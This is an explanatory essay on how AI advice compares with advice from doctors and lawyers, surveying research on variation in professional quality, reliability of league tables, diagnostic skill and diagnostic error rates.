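# How AI advice compares with advice from doctors and lawyers, given how much professionals vary

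## What counts as good advice and how an adviser's quality is measured

Medical and legal advice has traditionally come from licensed professionals, who look into a person's situation, judge what is wrong and recommend what to do. Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in conversation. They now offer something similar to anyone with a phone. The two are hard to compare because doctors and lawyers differ among themselves, so the result depends on which professional the AI is compared with, and because many people who need a professional never reach one.

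A 55-year-old woman has felt tightness in her chest all week when climbing stairs, and a tenant whose landlord is suing him for eight months' rent has three weeks to file an answer. The best adviser for her is a leading cardiologist, and the best for him is a lawyer who has defended tenants in that court for twenty years. An average doctor or lawyer would be less good, and is a statistical abstraction rather than someone they could consult. The available adviser, the professional each could actually reach and afford, matters more to them. That may be a family doctor with an opening on Thursday for her, a volunteer at a legal aid clinic for him, or nobody. Either could also ask an LLM, search the web, or wait. The fallback is whatever a person uses when no professional is available, affordable or trusted.

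Whether AI is better than a doctor therefore depends on which doctor it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 patients like this woman the leading cardiologist would advise 95 correctly, the average doctor 85, the family doctor who can see her on Thursday 75, an LLM 82 and a web search 60. The LLM is then worse than the best doctor, slightly worse than the average one, and better than both the family doctor and a web search. A trial that compares an LLM with hand-picked specialists measures the gap to the top of the profession, so it is little help in judging whether the LLM would advise this woman better than the doctor she can see.

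In October 2023, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, named the comparison with the available adviser in One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*. He asked whether the best AI a person can use at a given time and place would solve a problem better than the best human actually able to help. He applied this to start-up founders without a co-founder and managers without a coach, but admitted that he had only hints and intuitions about the answer. He was more cautious about health care. He did not think GPT-4, the AI of the day, could provide it well or safely yet, but he also wrote that "for many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." His judgment of GPT-4 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The standard still applies, but it assumes that somebody can tell which adviser would do the better job, and the person seeking advice usually can't.

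### A service the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a service of this kind a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot reliably judge its quality even after receiving it. In 1970 Phillip Nelson divided goods into search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains the idea with car repairs. An owner whose car runs again can tell that the fault is gone, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked, and may not know whether the mechanic really replaced the part on the bill. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) puts doctors and lawyers first in its list of people who sell credence goods.

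Advice is arguably harder to judge than car repair. A car that still won't start is a clear sign of a bad repair, but the tightness in the woman's chest may fade whatever the doctor told her, and the tenant may lose even with an excellent lawyer because he did owe the rent.

Most of the economic work on credence goods concerns honesty. Economists distinguish undertreatment (the client gets less than the problem requires), overtreatment (the client gets more than it requires) and overcharging (the client is billed for work that wasn't done). Dulleck and Kerschbamer set differences in ability aside in a footnote, as a problem less specific to these markets. But clients' ignorance also lets mediocre experts go unnoticed, just as it lets dishonest ones oversell. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations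 than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That gap would be expected if surgeons treated informed patients differently, though part of it could reflect better health in doctors' families.

In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) found that letting sellers build a reputation made little difference, while making them liable for insufficient treatment made a large one. A laboratory market is very different from a doctor's practice, but the weak effect of reputation makes sense, because a reputation can reflect only what clients are able to observe.

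A licence is a more limited guide to an adviser's quality. Susan Case, director of testing at the body that writes much of the American bar exam, argued in The Bar Examiner in November 2009 that the exam is meant to identify people competent enough to practise, not to predict how well they will do so. She added that some lawyers with all the necessary knowledge still perform badly because they are disorganised, miss deadlines, drink or are dishonest. A pass mark keeps some people out, but clients can't use the licence to compare those who passed.

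### Good advice and good results

Good advice is the advice a capable person would give on the facts that were obtainable at the time. What happens afterwards is a different matter. A doctor can order the right tests, correctly put the risk of a heart attack at one in a hundred, send the patient home and lose her that night. A careless doctor can skip the tests and get away with it ninety-nine times. In rough form:

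Result = adviser's contribution + difficulty of the case + luck

Advisers often account for only a small part of the difference in outcomes. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) analysed 150,907 patients whom 1,744 doctors treated in Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals accounted for 12%. The rest came from differences between patients and from chance. A 5% share can still mean many lives across a health system, but it is small enough that a single doctor's death rate is a poor measure of that doctor's quality.

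An adviser's contribution can also combine more than one skill. *Diagnosing Expertise* (Currie and MacLeod, 2016) separates doctors' decision making from their skill at carrying out procedures, using caesarean sections as its case. Doctors with better procedural skill operate more on all mothers, while those with better judgement operate less on low-risk mothers and more on high-risk ones. An obstetrician with excellent technique and poor judgement might therefore have respectable results while operating on many women who didn't need it. Judgement is the relevant skill for a comparison with an LLM, which gives advice but doesn't perform surgery.

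### Ways of measuring quality

Economists account for difficult cases by estimating value-added, which is how much one professional changes outcomes compared with colleagues who handle similar cases. The estimate is most convincing when assignment is quasi-random, meaning that cases reach professionals by rota or shift and nobody chooses. *The Distribution of Doctor Quality* (Stoye, 2022) describes such a setting in English hospitals, where a heart attack patient is treated by whichever consultant cardiologist is working. The hospital does not publish the rota, the patient cannot choose the consultant, and the consultant cannot refuse the patient. Over enough shifts, every consultant sees much the same mix of patients, so lasting differences in survival must come from the consultants or their teams.

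In *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) did this calculation in stages for court-appointed defence lawyers in Texas. From each charge's result, they subtracted the result predicted by the type of charge, the defendant's age, sex and record, and the court and month. They then averaged the remainders for each lawyer, leaving out the month under study so that a case's own result did not affect the estimate used to study it. Finally, they adjusted each lawyer's average towards the overall mean, more strongly for lawyers with few cases.

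Value-added measures only recorded results, such as a death or a dismissed charge, so a lawyer gets no credit for explaining a plea offer kindly and clearly. It also compares professionals only with one another, so a court full of poor lawyers can look the same as a court full of good ones. The estimates can also change a lot between versions of a study. In his 2022 working paper, Stoye found that a doctor one standard deviation better than average cut deaths within a year by 3.6 percentage points. In the journal version, *The Distribution of Doctor Quality*, Stoye (2026) puts the figure at 1.0 percentage points.

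Sending an actor to pose as a patient or client avoids the problem of unknown difficulty, because the researcher knows the right answer in advance. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report an experiment in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty of them, or 27.8%, recommended treatment anyway, and they did so significantly more often when the patient appeared to be of low social status. This method comes closer than any other to observing an adviser's ordinary work. But a healthy actor can detect only overtreatment, and actors can't fake some conditions, such as a blocked artery. With lawyers, the method could test little beyond the first interview, because an actor can't bring a sham lawsuit to trial.

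Vignettes are written cases with an agreed answer, so every adviser can be given the same problem. An LLM can take them as easily as a person can, which makes them the obvious way to compare the two. They are less realistic than a consultation because the writer has already decided which facts matter, and finding those facts is a large part of an adviser's work. Advisers also know they are being tested. The nearest equivalent for lawyers is the study in *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983), in which 485 bar applicants spent two days on simulated oral and written legal tasks. Klein concluded that these tasks and the bar exam measured similar but not identical skills.

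Expert reviewers can instead go through an adviser's real files and ask whether each step met the accepted standard. This judges the advice itself rather than the result, which may not reflect how good the advice was. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* summarises a study of the charts of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks. Board-certified doctors were more likely to give the recommended drugs, but their patients did not die less often. Another study in the same review did find lower mortality among certified doctors' patients. Files also contain only what the adviser wrote down, so they don't show which questions a doctor failed to ask. And a reviewer who knows that the patient died will find it hard to judge the notes impartially.

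Exam scores are easy to collect and compare, and in medicine higher scores go with lower patient mortality. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 admissions. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died in that time, this is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025) reported the same 8% for a newer open-book test that more than 4,000 doctors took. In the Pennsylvania data, Abulela and colleagues found that a licensing score one standard deviation higher went with 6% lower odds of death. The results agree with one another, although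 organisations that set the exams were involved in this research and patients were not randomly assigned to doctors.

In law, by contrast, exam scores seem to be only weakly linked to the quality of a lawyer's work. *Putting the Bar to the Test*, by Scott, Goggin and colleagues, compared the bar exam scores of 524 recently licensed Nevada lawyers with ratings of their work by supervisors, peers and judges. A score one standard deviation higher went with ratings about 4% higher from judges, 2% higher from supervisors and no higher from peers. According to UC Law SF, the law school of two of the authors, nearly half of those who had failed at the first attempt did at least as well in practice as those who had passed. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman point out in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that two days of writing cannot test whether someone can counsel a client, investigate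 facts or negotiate, which may be one reason the link is weak.

Another possible reason is that ratings measure lawyers' quality poorly. The Nevada lawyers named their own raters, and few people nominate someone who thinks badly of them. Supervisors, peers and judges agreed with one another only modestly. Case had already warned that it is hard to find suitable raters and to make sure they are unbiased and equally strict. Medical evidence partly supports her warning. Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that supervisors gave each doctor at the end of training, and high ratings were not associated with any of the patient outcomes they examined. The weak link in Nevada could therefore mean that bar exams fail to measure good lawyering or that the raters could not recognise it.

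### Why raw league tables mislead

A client might think it enough to publish how often each lawyer's cases are dismissed and how many of each surgeon's patients die, since courts and hospitals already have those figures.

One objection is that a lawyer who takes hopeless cases will look bad in a raw table of results, however many cases it covers. Even if a rota gave every lawyer the same mix of cases, luck would still affect the results, and it is a larger problem than most people expect. Just over 1% of patients die after a procedure to open a blocked heart artery, and the cardiologist Jacob Doll told Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2017) that any given doctor may have only one or two such deaths a year. The difference between one death and two doubles a doctor's death rate and could easily be due to chance.

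Statisticians express the problem as reliability, the share of the differences in a table that is real:

Reliability = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

Reliability runs from 0, where every difference in the table is noise, to 1, where every difference reflects quality. The true variance is the square of the spread, the standard deviation of true quality among advisers in one profession. Sampling variance is the variance due to luck. For a yes-or-no result such as a dismissal, it equals p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average rate and n is the number of cases. Healthcare Economist's *How do you measure whether a quality measure is reliable?* takes this version from a 2009 tutorial by the statistician John Adams. Mikdash and colleagues used the same ratio to decide how far to move each lawyer's estimate towards the mean.

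Suppose a lawyer has 100 cases in a court that dismisses 53% of cases on average, and the true spread among lawyers is 2.4 percentage points. Both figures come from the Texas data, but the 2.4 is best treated as an assumption. The economists measured the spread after pulling the estimates closer together, so the true spread is probably larger.

- True variance: 0.024² = 0.000576.
- Sampling variance: 0.53 × 0.47 / 100 = 0.00249, which is a standard error of about 5 points.
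- Reliability: 0.000576 / (0.000576 + 0.00249) = 0.19.

Suppose this lawyer wins dismissals in 63 of the 100 cases, ten points above average. The best estimate of the lawyer's true advantage is the lead multiplied by the reliability, 10 × 0.19, or 1.9 points, with luck accounting for the other eight. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, there is about one chance in five that the lawyer is actually worse than average. A lawyer who was truly ten points better would be more than four standard deviations above average, and a county would hardly ever have one.

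More cases help, but slowly.

| Cases per lawyer | Standard error (points) | Reliability | Expected true lead of a lawyer who looks 10 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.3 | 0.06 | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.19 | 1.9 points |
| 433 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.70 | 7.0 points |

The Texas lawyers had few cases, with a median of 29 charges in ten years. How far a lead shrinks also depends on how much lawyers really differ. If the true spread were 4.8 points, twice the assumed figure, 100 cases would give a reliability of 0.48, and the ten-point lead would shrink only to 4.8 points. League tables work best where professionals differ a lot and handle many similar cases.

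Official and commercial scorecards often fall short of that standard. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010) examined how health plans in Massachusetts graded doctors by cost. It found that most doctors' cost scores missed the usual thresholds for reliability, so a plan had a substantial chance of putting a given doctor in the wrong class. *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2021) compared the quality scores that Medicare gave 38,830 clinicians with complication rates after surgery at their hospitals, and found no association. Cardiac surgeons were a partial exception, because low scores went with more deaths and readmissions after bypass operations. Reliability figures also need some care, because different methods of calculating them can give different results, as Nieser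 and Sox-Harris note in *Differentiating quality of care across health care providers*.

If a client chooses between two lawyers from the worked example, each with 100 cases, picking the one with the better record finds the better lawyer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. Researchers can learn more because they can look at the whole profession at once. Luck alone would give the lawyers' dismissal rates a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 5.5, the excess variance implies that the lawyers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. An economist with a few hundred lawyers' records can therefore estimate how much lawyers differ without being able to tell a defendant which ones are good.

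## How much doctors differ in skill

One of the clearest estimates of how much doctors differ comes from Stoye's study of English cardiologists. About 14 in every 100 patients die within the year. A cardiologist one standard deviation better than average lowers that rate by 1.0 percentage points (7%), saving about one patient in every 100. If quality follows a bell curve, a patient's risk of dying within the year is about 15.6% with a cardiologist at the 10th percentile of quality and 13.0% with one at the 90th.

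The figure covers only senior cardiologists. English consultants have spent at least five years at medical school, two in basic training and five in a cardiology residency. Trainees, who may differ more, are left out. More than a quarter of the consultants worked in several hospitals during the 13 years of data, which allowed Stoye to separate the doctor's effect from the hospital's. But a consultant may leave the procedure to a colleague, and the records don't show who carried it out. The estimate therefore combines medical skill with effort and the ability to run a team.

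A cardiologist can also be better at treating some types of patients than others. Stoye calculated that hospitals could reduce deaths by 4% if they matched each type of patient with the doctors on their staff who had a comparative advantage in treating that type.

Differences in skill are harder to find in primary care, where few patients are in immediate danger and a mistake may take years to do harm. In *Doing More with Less*, Currie and Zhang (2021) studied the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the public health system for American veterans. Their data cover 802,777 men and 7,548 primary care providers at 725 clinics. The providers include doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and each leads a small team. New patients ask for a date and get whichever provider is free, so within a given clinic and month, patients are matched to providers almost at random.

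Currie and Zhang gave each provider three scores based on what happened to new patients over the next three years. The first counted hospital stays and emergency visits for mental health problems, and the second counted those for heart and circulatory problems. The third counted hospital stays for conditions such as diabetes and asthma, which good primary care can usually keep under control. Currie and Zhang then checked whether the scores predicted deaths, which they had not used to calculate them. Patients whose provider scored one standard deviation better were 0.20 to 0.23 percentage points less likely to die within three years, depending on the score, against an average risk of 5.5%. This is about two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

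The differences in hospital use were much larger. A provider one standard deviation better on the mental health score had 31% fewer patients who needed hospital or emergency care for a mental health problem. Deaths are a crude measure of skill in primary care because most of the harm a mediocre provider does isn't fatal.

The scores were fairly stable over time. Scores from 2005–2011 and 2012–2017 had a correlation of about 0.8 for mental health and circulatory problems, and 0.49 for the third group of conditions, among providers with enough patients in both periods. Correlations between a provider's scores on different kinds of problems were only 0.35 to 0.40. Patients of providers who scored a standard deviation higher on mental health were 13.3% less likely to die by suicide, while a high score on circulatory care made no difference to suicides. A veteran with depression and a veteran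 with heart failure might therefore do best with different providers.

In *Does Your Doctor Matter?*, the economists Ginja, Riise and colleagues (2025) reported far larger differences between family doctors in Norway, but their figure is hard to believe. When a Norwegian doctor retires or shortens their patient list, a computer randomly reassigns the affected patients to other doctors in the municipality who have room. The economists used these reassignments to study deaths within two years among patients aged 55 or over, and concluded that a doctor one standard deviation better raised the chance of survival by 15.7 percentage points. Yet only about 3% of the patients died, and no doctor can reduce a 3% risk by 15.7 points. Even if every doctor lost either all of their patients or none, an average death rate of 3% would limit the standard deviation to about 17 points.

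The estimate also changed between drafts: Ginja, Riise and colleagues (2022) had put it at 12.2 points. Their adjustment for luck treated an average of 94% of each doctor's measured difference as real. That would be remarkable for an outcome as rare as death within two years, although they found no sign that noise was a problem when they checked. The English and American figures are a safer guide, and they suggest that a doctor one standard deviation better than average prevents roughly 4% to 7% of deaths.

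### Skill and the threshold for a diagnosis

Death rates can show that doctors differ, but not what the better ones do differently. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 similar chest X-rays, and one reports pneumonia in 110 and the other in 170. The one who reports more may be more cautious, or may be worse at telling pneumonia from a harmless shadow. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a way to distinguish these explanations using 5.5 million chest X-rays from the VHA.

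Anyone who has to answer yes or no can miss a real case or raise a false alarm. Skill and caution affect how often each mistake happens. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Pneumonias found | False alarms | Total diagnosed | Pneumonias missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and strict | 85 | 25 | 110 | 15 |
| Skilled and cautious | 95 | 75 | 170 | 5 |
| Less skilled and cautious | 80 | 90 | 170 | 20 |

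The two skilled radiologists are equally good at reading X-rays but have different thresholds, meaning how suspicious an X-ray must look before they report pneumonia. The cautious one finds ten more cases but also raises 50 more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real cases a radiologist would find against the share of healthy patients they would wrongly diagnose, at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a radiologist along the curve, while greater skill means a higher curve, with more real cases found for the same number of false alarms. The less skilled radiologist in the table is on a lower curve.

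Researchers can't draw these curves directly from hospital records, because the records rarely reveal false alarms. A patient who takes antibiotics for pneumonia he never had gets better, and nobody learns of the mistake. Misses are easier to find, because a patient sent home without a diagnosis may soon come back with obvious pneumonia. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu counted a miss when a patient whose X-ray had been read as clear was diagnosed with pneumonia within the next ten days.

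They also relied on quasi-random assignment. Radiologists working at the same hospital at similar times read X-rays from similar patients, so the true share with pneumonia, S, should be about the same for each. As shares of all patients:

Diagnosis rate = true positives + false positives

Miss rate = S − true positives

Suppose two radiologists have the same skill, but one diagnoses pneumonia in an extra 1% of patients. Each extra diagnosis either catches a real case, which lowers the miss rate, or is a false alarm, which leaves it unchanged. The miss rate would therefore fall by between zero and one percentage point. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia, those who diagnosed it more often would never have higher miss rates.

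In the data, however, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, like the less skilled radiologist in the table compared with the skilled, strict one. Differences in threshold alone can't produce this pattern, so radiologists must also differ in skill. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. When radiologists were ranked by miss rate instead, the same move raised the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

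Less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu explain this by arguing that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so those who find the images hard to read sensibly report more of the doubtful ones as pneumonia. In their model, differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. If they are right, better training would help more than a rule that made everyone use the same threshold, which could do harm by stopping less skilled radiologists from compensating.

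The ten-day measure is imperfect because some patients develop pneumonia only after the X-ray, and others go to a different hospital when they get worse. Neither problem should favour one radiologist over another when patients are assigned almost at random, but the miss rates only approximate how often radiologists misread images. The method is still useful well beyond radiology. A doctor or an AI model that called every X-ray positive would miss no cases, so the number of real cases an adviser catches means little without the number of false alarms.

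To separate obstetricians' judgement from their surgical skill, Currie and MacLeod used records of all births in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006. From about 30 recorded conditions they calculated how suitable each mother was for a caesarean by the usual standards of the state's doctors. They then estimated two numbers for each doctor:

Chance of a caesarean = F(θ × suitability + γ)

F turns the sum into a probability. The slope, θ, measures how strongly the doctor's decisions respond to the mother's condition, and Currie and MacLeod treat it as diagnostic skill. The constant, γ, is the doctor's general tendency to operate, which depends on surgical skill, fees and other factors. A doctor with a slope near zero operates on low-risk and high-risk women at almost the same rate.

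When diagnostic skill was one standard deviation higher, caesareans were 15.5% less common among the lower-risk half of mothers and 5.5% more common among the higher-risk half. Bad outcomes for mother or baby fell by 15.3% in the lower-risk half and 9.1% in the higher-risk half. A hospital that told all its obstetricians to operate less would wrongly push the best decision makers to perform fewer caesareans on their riskiest patients.

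Surgical skill, which Currie and MacLeod could measure only through a proxy, seemed to matter even more. An improvement of one standard deviation was associated with about half as many bad outcomes in both groups. Both results are weaker evidence than the VHA studies, because women often choose their obstetrician and birth records leave out things a doctor can see. The slope also compares each doctor with usual practice in New Jersey, which may not have been ideal.

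### Spending more without better results

*Physician Practice Style and Healthcare Costs* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Léger, 2017) examined whether ordering many tests is a sign of a careful doctor. The study used data from emergency departments in Montreal, where doctors rotate between shifts with simple cases and shifts with difficult ones. It covered nine months of visits in 2006 for angina, appendicitis and transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke), and tracked each patient's contacts with the health system over the following 90 days.

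Gowrisankaran and colleagues included patients diagnosed with transient ischaemic attacks and patients diagnosed with conditions that have similar symptoms, such as migraine and epilepsy. They did this because doctors can get the diagnosis wrong. If they had included only the first group, a doctor who mistakes migraines for transient ischaemic attacks would have appeared to prevent a lot of strokes.

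Doctors in the same department differed a great deal in costs and hospital admissions. For patients with possible angina, the gap in first-visit costs between doctors at the 10th and 90th percentiles ranged from about $8 in one department to $46 in another, while the average cost was $53. For possible appendicitis, the same gap in hospital admissions within five days ranged from 0.16 to 0.72 per patient, while the average was 0.22. Some of this gap is probably luck, because the largest is over three times the average and nine months of records include few cases for each doctor.

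Higher spending often went with worse results. Doctors who spent more on possible appendicitis had more patients return to an emergency department within five days (a correlation of 0.48), as did those who spent more on possible angina (0.22). But doctors who spent more on possible angina also had slightly fewer patients admitted to hospital between six and 90 days later. Gowrisankaran and colleagues suggest that doctors order more when they are unsure. The VHA data fit that explanation, since providers with better scores ordered fewer laboratory panels and scans, and those a standard deviation better at circulatory care sent 9.6% fewer patients to cardiologists.

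Extra tests can also make up for less expertise. For 13 years, a veterans' hospital in a large American city randomly assigned patients to teams from two medical schools, one among the best in the country and the other ranked lower. The teams used the same wards, nurses, laboratories and specialists. *Returns to Physician Human Capital* (Doyle, Ewer and Wagner, 2008) compared nearly 30,000 of these patients. About 30% of the residents (doctors still in specialist training) from the higher-ranked programme had gone to a top-ten medical school, compared with 3% of those from the other. Nearly all of the higher-ranked programme's residents passed the internal medicine board exam first time, compared with about 85% of those from the other.

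The higher-ranked team's patients had stays that were 10% to 25% shorter and cheaper, with the largest savings in complicated cases, but they were no less likely to die or return to hospital. The lower-ranked team took longer to order a first test and then ordered more tests. It seems to have made equally good decisions, but more slowly and at greater expense.

This is strong evidence against a large health benefit from prestigious training, at least in a hospital where residents have supervisors and can consult the same specialists. It doesn't show that individual doctors are equally good, because Doyle and colleagues compared the averages of two groups, and each group could have contained both excellent and poor doctors.

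The trial could also have missed a small benefit. Suppose the higher-ranked team would have scored one standard deviation higher on a licensing exam. Exam studies suggest that its patients would then have had 6% lower odds of death. In the Pennsylvania data of Abulela and colleagues, where 2.7% of patients died in hospital, that would lower the death rate by about 0.16 percentage points. If death rates were similar in the veterans' hospital and each team had 15,000 patients, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.19 points between the teams.

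All of these doctors work in rich countries and have had years of regulated training. Quality may vary more where providers lack such training. For a 2012 article in Health Affairs, Das, Holla and colleagues trained local people in India to visit clinics and describe the symptoms of specific illnesses. In rural Madhya Pradesh, 67% of the providers in the sample reported having no medical qualification. Correct diagnoses were rare and wrong treatments common, and trained providers followed checklists of recommended questions and examinations only slightly better than untrained ones. These results can't be compared directly with the English standard deviation, but they suggest that the available adviser in a poor rural area may be much worse than anyone in the English or American data, and that a provider's qualifications may not be a good guide to the quality of care.

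### What a patient can find out in advance

Exam scores predict patient deaths, but patients generally can't look them up, and the scores would be only a rough guide if they could. In the Pennsylvania study, the true reduction in the odds of death for each standard deviation of exam score could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. The exam also seems to capture little of the difference between doctors. On the log-odds scale that Abulela and colleagues used, doctors' death rates had a standard deviation of about 0.45, while a standard deviation of exam score went with a change of only 0.06. Squaring the ratio gives about 2% of the variance between doctors. Exam scores probably account for a larger share of the true differences in quality, because patients weren't randomly assigned to doctors and some of the 0.45 reflects differences between patients.

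Board certification is easier to check than an exam score, but it had no significant link with deaths once Abulela and colleagues accounted for exam scores and other characteristics. An older study of heart patients, summarised in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, found that certification made no difference for those who had bypass surgery or catheterisation. Among heart attack patients who had no surgery, fewer died when a certified internist treated them.

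Where a doctor trained can also mislead patients. In Pennsylvania, patients of doctors who had graduated from medical schools outside the United States had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of doctors who had graduated from American schools, after adjustment for exam scores, patients' illnesses and other factors. That gap is larger than the one associated with a standard deviation of exam score. Reputation among colleagues may mislead too. Doyle and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors were more likely to name surgeons who had trained at prestigious programmes as the best in their area, although training at such a programme was not linked to patients' deaths.

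A doctor's specialty seems to be more useful. Doyle (2020), in *Physician Characteristics and Patient Survival*, compared heart failure patients who came through the emergency department when many cardiologists were available with those who came when few were. The first group was more likely to have a cardiologist treat them directly, had more invasive procedures and was more likely to survive the following year. Because patients don't time their emergencies around cardiologists' schedules, this is better evidence than a simple comparison of cardiologists with other doctors. It supports choosing the right kind of doctor but doesn't help a patient choose between two cardiologists.

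Age is a poor guide to a doctor's skill. Older providers were somewhat more effective in the VHA, but in Norway doctors ten years older scored slightly worse, by 5% of a standard deviation. Busy doctors did a little better in both places. Currie and Zhang found some evidence that nurse practitioners and physician assistants were more effective than doctors at primary care in the VHA. In Norway, all the characteristics and habits that Ginja and colleagues could observe, including age, sex, specialisation and practice style, explained less than 1% of the variation in their measure of quality.

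Norwegians can rate their doctor from 1 to 5 on the website legelisten.no, where the average doctor received 13 ratings a year. Ginja and colleagues found no relationship between these ratings and patients' survival either. Norwegians can change doctor up to twice a year. Those who did tended to choose popular, experienced, female and specialised doctors, but not the ones whose patients lived longer. They may have been unable to tell which doctors were better, or they may have wanted something else, such as kindness or short waits.

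The doubts about the Norwegian measure of quality also apply to the result on ratings. If the measure is mostly noise, ratings couldn't match it however perceptive patients were. It does seem to contain some real information, since patients of doctors who scored a standard deviation higher were 2.4 percentage points less likely to need urgent care in the following year. So the result is suggestive, but it would be more convincing with a better measure.

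Patients could instead compare doctors' own records. *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients* covers 1,099 American doctors who specialise in hospital care. The median doctor had 98 Medicare admissions, and 7.7% of patients died within 30 days. With 98 admissions, chance alone gives a doctor's death rate a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. If the doctors' true death rates have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, as those of English cardiologists do over a year, the reliability of their recorded rates is only 0.12. A patient choosing between two such doctors would pick the better one about 61% of the time by going to the one with the lower death rate.

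## How often diagnoses are wrong

The estimates of skill so far compare doctors with one another, so they can't show how often a typical doctor gets a diagnosis wrong. Direct estimates of that range from about 2% to more than 40%, mainly because researchers count different things as errors, study different patients and divide by different totals.

### What counts as an error

Suppose her family doctor tells the 55-year-old woman with tightness in her chest that she has strained a muscle, and three weeks later a cardiologist diagnoses angina. One way to count errors is to compare the first diagnosis with a later, presumably better one. By that standard the family doctor was wrong, whatever the woman said at the first visit.

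A stricter definition counts only missed opportunities, where the doctor had enough evidence to do better. The family doctor missed an opportunity if the woman said the tightness came on whenever she climbed stairs, but perhaps not if she mentioned only a sore chest after moving furniture. Other researchers count delays beyond a set limit, so a three-week delay is an error under a two-week limit but not under a four-week one. The narrowest definition counts only errors that harmed the patient, and her case would qualify if she had a heart attack while she waited.

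*Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* quotes the US National Academy of Medicine's broad definition of diagnostic error, which covers any failure to explain a patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. A doctor who reaches the right diagnosis but never tells the patient has therefore made a diagnostic error.

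The share of diagnoses counted as wrong can vary more than threefold in the same patients, depending on how error is defined. *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay* (Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues, 2019) studied 755 patients admitted to a Swiss university hospital through its emergency department. The emergency diagnosis differed from the main discharge diagnosis in 42% of cases, but the difference was clinically meaningful in only 12%. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review for a US government agency, counted that 12% as errors, whether or not they were preventable.

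The time limit for counting a delay as an error matters just as much for cancer. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) puts the error rate for colorectal cancer at 9.6%, with a plausible range of 8.4% to 47.7%. The range is wide because some studies count a short delay as an error and others count only a long one. The figures also leave out false alarms, in which patients are told they have a disease they don't have.

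### From patient records to a rate

Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) give a widely cited estimate for American clinics in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*. Their main data covered a year of primary care visits in two large health systems. There were more than 200,000 records, too many to read, so they used a computer to find visits that were followed by something unexpected. Two reviewers then read samples of those records and of ordinary ones, looking for missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis.

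| What happened within 14 days of the visit | Visits | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in all such visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital stay | 1,086 | 674 | 141 | 20.9% | 227 |
| Unscheduled return visit | 14,777 | 669 | 36 | 5.4% | 795 |
| Neither | 193,810 | 614 | 13 | 2.1% | 4,104 |

The last column adds up to 5,126 errors among 81,483 patients, a rate of 6.29%. About 80.5% of American adults see a doctor outside hospital in a given year, which lowers the rate to 5.06% of all adults. After adding delayed diagnoses of two cancers, Singh and colleagues arrived at 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year.

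Four-fifths of the estimated errors come from the bottom row, where the reviewers found only 13 errors. With so few, chance alone could put the rate among clinic patients anywhere from about 4% to 10%. The rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing the same 5,126 errors by visits instead of patients gives 2.4%. For lung cancer, doctors were slow to follow up a warning sign in 127 of 587 patients. That is 21.6% of people with the disease, but only about 0.013% of American adults each year.

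All these figures also depend on reviewers' judgement. For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021), two family doctors independently read the records of about 100 random consultations at each of 21 English practices. One flagged a possible error in 6.6% of consultations and the other in 5.1%, but they mostly flagged different consultations. At least one of them flagged 207, and both flagged only 35.

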